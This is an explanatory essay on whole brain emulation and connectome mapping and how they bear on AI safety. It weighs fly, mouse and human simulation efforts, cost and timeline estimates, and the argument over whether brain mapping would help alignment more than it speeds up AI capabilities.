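Within about two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington published a "digital sphinx", a simulated worm brain that makes a fly's body walk. They trained an additional network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that a randomly wired brain could do the same. Shiu partly agreed, saying "this is not a full blown copy of a fly".

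The criticism is strongest for walking, which trained controllers produce in both cases. The brain model more plausibly drives the decision to groom or eat, since Eon used command neurons whose roles other researchers had already identified. A test with shuffled wiring would help show how much the connectome contributes, but Eon didn't release its code.

On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus announced a more complete map, showing the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, so a simulation can now follow signals from the brain down to the neurons that move the muscles. Within days, hobbyists had simulated flies playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available source and found that most don't run a full loop from sensation to movement.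 The Beat Saber fly had overlearned one song and couldn't play others.

Computing power is no longer the obstacle for insects. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of all 166,700 neurons that runs 1.46 times faster than a real fly on one consumer graphics card. Mammal brains are harder to simulate. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. Biophysically detailed models like this one need measured wiring, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the team filled in individual connections from coarser data on cell types and regions.

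The problem is worse in humans. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring they extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's head. Such a model can have the right number of neurons and still provide little evidence about whether emulation works.

A better test may come from a much smaller brain. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish while it behaved, and then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. This extends the MICrONS method to nearly a whole brain. Schons expected the finished wiring map in 2026. Researchers could then test how well a model built from the wiring predicts the recorded activity.

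### Learning the brain from its activity

Mineault and colleagues consider simulating a whole brain from the physical details up "likely to be many years out" and very wasteful of computing power. They propose a less demanding alternative, the embodied digital twin, which doesn't need a connectome. Researchers train a network on recordings of an animal to predict the next moment of neural activity and movement from the moments before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. They then connect the network to a virtual body, where each movement changes the model's next sensory input.

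This approach avoids the scan and the proofreading, and extends what the sensory twin of the MICrONS mouse already does for vision, but it needs far more recording. The largest recordings sample about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 70 million at the 200 samples a second that Schons assumes would take 700 times as many measurements per second.

More data of the same kind might not be enough either, because several different models often fit passive recordings equally well. Researchers would also have to switch neurons on and off and check that the twin reacts as the animal does. Without such tests, an embodied twin could be accurate in familiar situations and wrong in new ones. That would be a serious weakness for safety research, because people most want a human-like system to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Still, researchers can build and test partial twins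 now, which they can't do with an emulation.

### When an emulation might arrive

Schons, who led the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, expects a well-validated emulation of a fly or larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million of investment. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse taking ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. The figures are also for a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, without any one person's memories.

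Schons estimates that scanning a human brain with today's equipment would alone cost about $100 billion, so even the optimistic figure for humans assumes further progress. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

Others expect a longer wait. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the first roadmap for emulation in 2008, gives a median estimate of 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*. In a 2025 study, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists, whose median estimates were about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. Schons works on emulation and assumes that someone pays for it, which probably explains part of the gap.

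These dates matter to AI safety only in relation to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. djbinder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and so sees "essentially no overlap" with emulation. That conclusion depends heavily on the AI forecast. If AGI arrived only around 2050, Schons's optimistic date for emulation would come before it, but Sandberg's and the surveyed neuroscientists' dates still wouldn't.

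AI may also speed up emulation, as it already speeds up proofreading and software work. The male fly map took ten years, but Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected it to Minecraft in two days with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 新智元 reports. AI can't speed up the chemistry and biology in the same way. Even with a superintelligent AI working on the problem, djbinder estimates that it would take three to twelve months to find the neurons' rules, two to four months to test the method on a mouse, and two to four months to scan a human. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing the tissue takes weeks.

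Those stages add up to between 7 and 20 months if they run one after another and nothing goes badly wrong. The fastest version also assumes that enough equipment is available. By the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in three months would require about 64,000 of the fast light microscopes that its $4 billion estimate relies on. The number of months is guesswork, but there is good reason to expect a delay, because an emulation has to wait for tissue to be processed, while an AI system can be improved by changing its software.

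Running the emulation would also take a lot of computing power. With moderately detailed neurons, simulating a human brain in real time takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations a second, 98% of them for synapses. That would require about 200,000 H100s, a common AI chip, at their usable speed. Most of that work is unnecessary, because the simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second while a typical neuron fires only a few times. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, memory becomes the limit. The synapses' current states take up about 3.5 petabytes and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs roughly 40,000 chips. Discarding the weakest synapses might reduce that to 10,000, but nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such pruning.

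One emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, and would run at up to about five times human speed. djbinder made these estimates with the help of Anthropic's Claude and calls them rough. Schons's estimate is similar, at 20,000 chips, but assumes much simpler neurons. Even if the true cost were ten times lower, hiring a person would usually be cheaper, and any AI capable enough to have made the emulation possible would probably be cheaper still. An emulation would therefore be worth running only because it was a copy of a human mind, not for the amount of thinking it could do.

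## Whether brain mapping helps safety more than it speeds up AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons why a copy of a human mind might be safer than other AI. People would understand it better, because they already know how human minds behave. It would inherit human values. The step from human-level to superhuman intelligence would probably take longer, which would give people more time to react.

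All three are open to doubt. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for its neurons might not behave like any mind people know. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder warns that such an emulation could be "effectively drunk or insane", and expects developers to test language models far more thoroughly than an emulation. Human values don't guarantee good behaviour either, given the wars and favouritism that Mineault and colleagues mention. Making an emulation smarter might also change its values, since even common drugs alter personality. The slower pace would last only if everyone held back other kinds of AI, which djbinder expects to be ahead by then.

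Mineault and colleagues reply that emulations only have to be safer than the alternatives. That standard is reasonable, but safer emulations don't help if the alternatives arrive decades earlier. Their proposal to copy selected properties of the brain, such as the capacity to cooperate, could help sooner, but researchers would have to find out how the brain produces cooperation.

### Byrnes's argument for mapping

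Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works mostly on the brain, suggested in 2023 where to look. Steering circuits are the circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, thought to generate innate drives and reward signals. Byrnes thinks they are also the source of human social instincts, and argues roughly as follows:

1. The cortex and a few other large regions run general-purpose learning algorithms.
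2. The steering circuits supply the drives that those algorithms learn to satisfy.
3. A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has learned, much like a list of a trained network's weights. It reveals only indirectly how the animal learned it.
4. A wiring map of the steering circuits shows how drives are built, because these regions contain many specialised circuits that each do a particular job.
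5. Engineers need a powerful learning algorithm to build AGI, but they don't need to know how to make it kind.

So better connectomics should teach people more about giving an AI good motives than about making it capable. Byrnes also cares about the order of discovery, because if researchers work out the cortex first, people will have algorithms capable of AGI without knowing how to make them compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way, because nearly all the researchers with a talent for AI study the cortex and other learning regions. They ask how a reward changes what the brain has learned, but rarely how the brain calculates the reward.

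The claim that AI engineers would learn little from cortical wiring has the most support. They gained little from the wiring rule that Ding's team confirmed with MICrONS data, since an ordinary network developed the same rule in standard training. Byrnes notes that neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, and he doubts that a whole-brain map would show anything about a small patch of cortex that a cheaper study hadn't. But MICrONS recorded activity as well as wiring, and IARPA paid for both in the hope of finding algorithms. The claim is therefore stronger for a map of wiring alone than for functional connectomics, which combines the two.

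The division between learning and steering is less certain, and Byrnes presents it as a theory. People learn many of their values, such as loyalty to a profession or a belief in fair trials, so a map of the steering circuits might show where those values start but not how they develop.

In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), an essay that opposes most research of this kind, Byrnes wrote that the steering regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate the job would take centuries. Connectomics wouldn't replace these studies, but it could show which groups to study first. A plain wiring map doesn't show hormones or neuropeptides (small proteins that neurons use as signals), which matter a great deal in the hypothalamus. Byrnes would like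 maps that include neuropeptides and their receptors.

Rodents' drives may also tell us little about human ones. Byrnes has "serious concerns" that human social drives differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's. A mouse map could still help researchers learn how brains build drives in general, but they might need a human map to understand compassion. Byrnes suggests aiming for a basic human map around 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short.

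Knowledge of rewards could also make AI more capable. Curiosity is a drive, and an AI with a well-designed form of it might learn faster. Byrnes's claim is more convincing for compassion, which an AI doesn't need to solve problems.

The argument matters most if AGI learns from rewards in a brain-like way. In 2023 Byrnes expected language models to plateau before they could transform the world. They have since improved so much that betting on a plateau is riskier. If AGI develops from language models, knowledge of steering circuits will help only if somebody can adapt it to those models.

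### From visual cortex to reward circuits

By Byrnes's reasoning, researchers can learn little about motives from the part of the brain that MICrONS mapped. Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne's *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025) calls such fragments of cortex "scientifically dazzling but strategically insufficient" for guiding AI, because they leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. The project's methods are more useful for this purpose than its map, because the same kinds of software can trace neurons in other regions.

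Marblestone and Payne propose a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative that would map five whole brains in five years for $150 million. They chose animals with contrasting social lives:

| Brain | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Laboratory mouse, male and female | The standard laboratory animal, with both sexes mapped |
| Prairie vole | Forms monogamous bonds |
| Tree shrew | Closer to primates and highly territorial |
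| Naked mole-rat | Lives in unusually cooperative colonies |

If a circuit appears in all the species, it probably does something basic. If it differs between the vole and the mouse, it might help explain why voles form lasting bonds. But the two species differ in many other ways, and with one or two brains of each, researchers would need further experiments to tell which difference matters.

The schedule is fast. In the first year, the project would image about ten cubic millimetres, ten times the MICrONS volume. By the end of the second, it would have mapped a complete male mouse brain, about 500 cubic millimetres. Researchers would label the reward circuits in the third year and add three more species in the fourth.

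The budget comes to $30 million a brain, a cost that Marblestone and Payne think light microscopes and barcodes will soon make possible. About $50 million of the total would buy equipment that the project could use for every brain. Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions, so the whole budget might not cover one. Marblestone and Payne know this technology well, but they also have a stake in it. Payne runs the barcode developer E11 Bio, and Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates temporary non-profits of the kind they want the government to fund.

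Their idea has had some success in Washington. On 21 July 2026 the White House published *Science*, a report on research policy. The report recommends "moonshot infrastructure" to map the connections in mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for 'moonshot infrastructure' for connectomics*. Byrnes says a White House document on funding priorities cited the Marblestone and Payne proposal, in which he had some part. But the passage The Transmitter quotes justifies the mapping by its value for depression, addiction and autism, and the article gives no budget.

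The plan has no clear source of money yet. Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, set out research priorities for the 2028 federal budget. Their list of national missions covers AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors, but not connectomics. They mention neuroscience only as one of the biological sciences that agencies should support. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal as *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, has a banner on the proposal's page saying that projects like this "need people to build them".

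Health research offers another route. In May 2026, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, invited applications to develop technology for producing wiring diagrams of entire brains (NIH, 2026). The call is part of the government's BRAIN Initiative, which ultimately aims to treat brain disorders. The initiative's funding grew to $680 million by 2023 but fell to $321 million in fiscal 2025, according to The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers dream big amid shifts in leadership, funding*.

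Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, told The Transmitter that a moonshot could crowd out curiosity-driven research. That would also weaken the safety case for brain mapping, because Byrnes expects small laboratories to do the experiments needed to interpret the map. If the moonshot took their funding, fewer researchers might be able to work out what the parts of the hypothalamus do, even with an excellent wiring diagram.

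### Turning a circuit into a training signal

Marblestone and Payne hope the maps will provide a "reference design" for artificial motives. They don't describe how a pattern of neurons would become a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training.

Researchers who wanted to copy whatever makes a vole care for its partner would have to find the relevant neurons, then switch them on and off in living voles to learn what triggers them and what they do. The triggers probably include smells, touch and hormones. A language model has none of these, so the researchers would have to decide which events in its training should count as equivalent, and they could not determine that from a wiring map.

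Human compassion is even harder to understand. A person can feel it on reading that a friend has lost a job, but genes can't contain the idea of a job. The steering circuits must somehow respond to ideas that the cortex has learned, so researchers would need to understand how the two connect. This makes it harder to study motives without also learning something about how the cortex works.

Even with a good reward function, the trained AI might learn an unintended goal that happens to score well. Marblestone and Payne criticise current training, in which people rate a model's answers, because it seems to shape the model's outward behaviour without changing its hidden goals. A reward function copied from a vole would also work by scoring behaviour, so it could fail in the same way.

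More general lessons may be easier to use. Marblestone and Payne point out that mammals have several reward signals, some of which compete, and that this redundancy helps keep impulses in check. Engineers could already test whether this idea works in AI by training a system with several competing rewards, though a connectome might help them choose and balance the signals.

### The danger of partial emulations

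Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose essay argues against emulation research, thinks a true human emulation would be very good for humanity. It might be able to improve its own mind and prevent an AI catastrophe. He objects to what researchers would produce before they achieved one.

An emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain, and some are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will succeed with some years before the rest. Each success gives them a partial brain emulation, a working model of some part or aspect of a brain. Benson-Tilsen expects AI developers to use such models, or the methods for making them, to build more capable AI. For example, somebody could copy an emulated mouse cortex, make it much larger and train it. On this view, a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and most projects that make real progress will end up in that range.

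Filling gaps with machine learning makes this worse. If researchers can't measure how neurons change over several days, they may train a network to produce a substitute that works. But it's much easier to train a network to be useful than to be human or good. The resulting emulation could resemble a person for 30 seconds, then become less like one as the artificial parts increasingly determine its behavior. Each artificial part also weakens the claim that the emulation has human values.

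The digital twin of the MICrONS mouse already has this problem on a small scale, since its core may not work the way the cortex does. This does little harm when predicting responses to films, but it would matter a great deal if people trusted an emulation because it was supposed to think like a human.

Benson-Tilsen considers two ways to avoid the danger. Researchers could work in secret until they had a complete emulation, but a project this large would probably leak. Or they could leave out the rules for long-term learning, but the emulation would then be accurate for a minute at most, and Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be about as useful as a language model. Benson-Tilsen was also asked how long an emulation would have to stay accurate for many copies working together to save the world, and doubted that 30 minutes would be enough but thought five to ten hours was just about plausible and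 a month would probably be enough. Emulations that stay accurate this long need the learning rules, which are also what AI developers would most want to copy.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that neuroscience has given AI little so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience itself hasn't got very far. Gershman's explanation is that brain data rarely reveal an algorithm to people who don't already know what to look for. If that is right, the risk of speeding up AI will stay small even as the data improve. One commenter on the essay similarly notes that researchers can already see every activation in a language model and still have no theory of intelligence. But this also counts against Byrnes's argument, which depends on brain data leading to understanding. The best answer is that a small, specialised circuit for one drive should be easier to understand than a whole cortex.

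Some well-funded groups hope brain data will reveal how intelligence works. Benson-Tilsen points to Flourish, a company with about $500 million, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces intelligent behaviour and consciousness, according to *Digital minds in 2025*. Benson-Tilsen concedes that if such a group finds the dangerous algorithms first, an emulation project will have little left to reveal.

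The essay makes a tentative exception for connectomics. Benson-Tilsen believes "a little bit" that mapping the brain without reverse-engineering its learning algorithm could help on balance, but thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier to build. Byrnes agrees that a project aiming at a complete human emulation would probably do harm. So the two disagree mainly about mapping, partly because they want different things from it.

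Benson-Tilsen would give up very little time before AGI for a better chance of solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. For example, Benson-Tilsen says shortening a 30-year pause in AI development by two years wouldn't be worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably arrive within 20 years whatever people do, so would accept a small acceleration for useful knowledge. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that reward research is much use if it avoids the question of how intelligence works, because people can't understand what values are without answering that question.

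### How much faster AI would arrive

djbinder estimates how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. The calculation assumes that neuroscience is responsible for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The range is 0.2 to 4 days. djbinder gets the 3% partly by reviewing major advances in deep learning. Neuroscience directly led to only two of them, the original idea of neural networks and the convolutional network, and it has contributed almost nothing in the last five years. The 3% is an average, and djbinder's most likely figure is zero. Both figures assume that neuroscience helps AI in small, steady steps. djbinder considers a rare breakthrough separately. A 20% chance per decade of a discovery that speeds AI up by five years would raise the 3% to 10% and the acceleration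 to about 2.6 days.

Benson-Tilsen's objection is about that kind of breakthrough, and even the higher figure is based on the assumption that emulation research is no more likely to produce one than other relevant neuroscience with the same budget. If a $100 million project instead had a 1% chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. Nobody knows whether 1% is too high or too low, so djbinder's figure is more useful as a summary of the past than as an upper limit on the risk.

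djbinder also calculates a tiny benefit. Spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points. Nearly all of that reduction comes from an unlikely case in which the world halts AI development long enough to finish an emulation. The estimate leaves out what people might learn about steering circuits along the way. djbinder notes that any useful findings about reward would come long before a finished emulation, so partial results could bring early safety benefits as well as early harm.

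Which effect is larger depends partly on what people do with the data. Markowitz wants to use brain circuits to build language models that reason better, which would make AI more capable. Schons hopes to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Marblestone and Payne themselves promote more efficient AI chips and American leadership in AI as benefits, and would publish maps of whole brains, including the cortex, in a viewer that any AI laboratory could use. A project that mapped only the hypothalamus and brainstem would give AI developers much less to work with. Byrnes also supports whole-brain maps, but is most enthusiastic about certain narrower projects.
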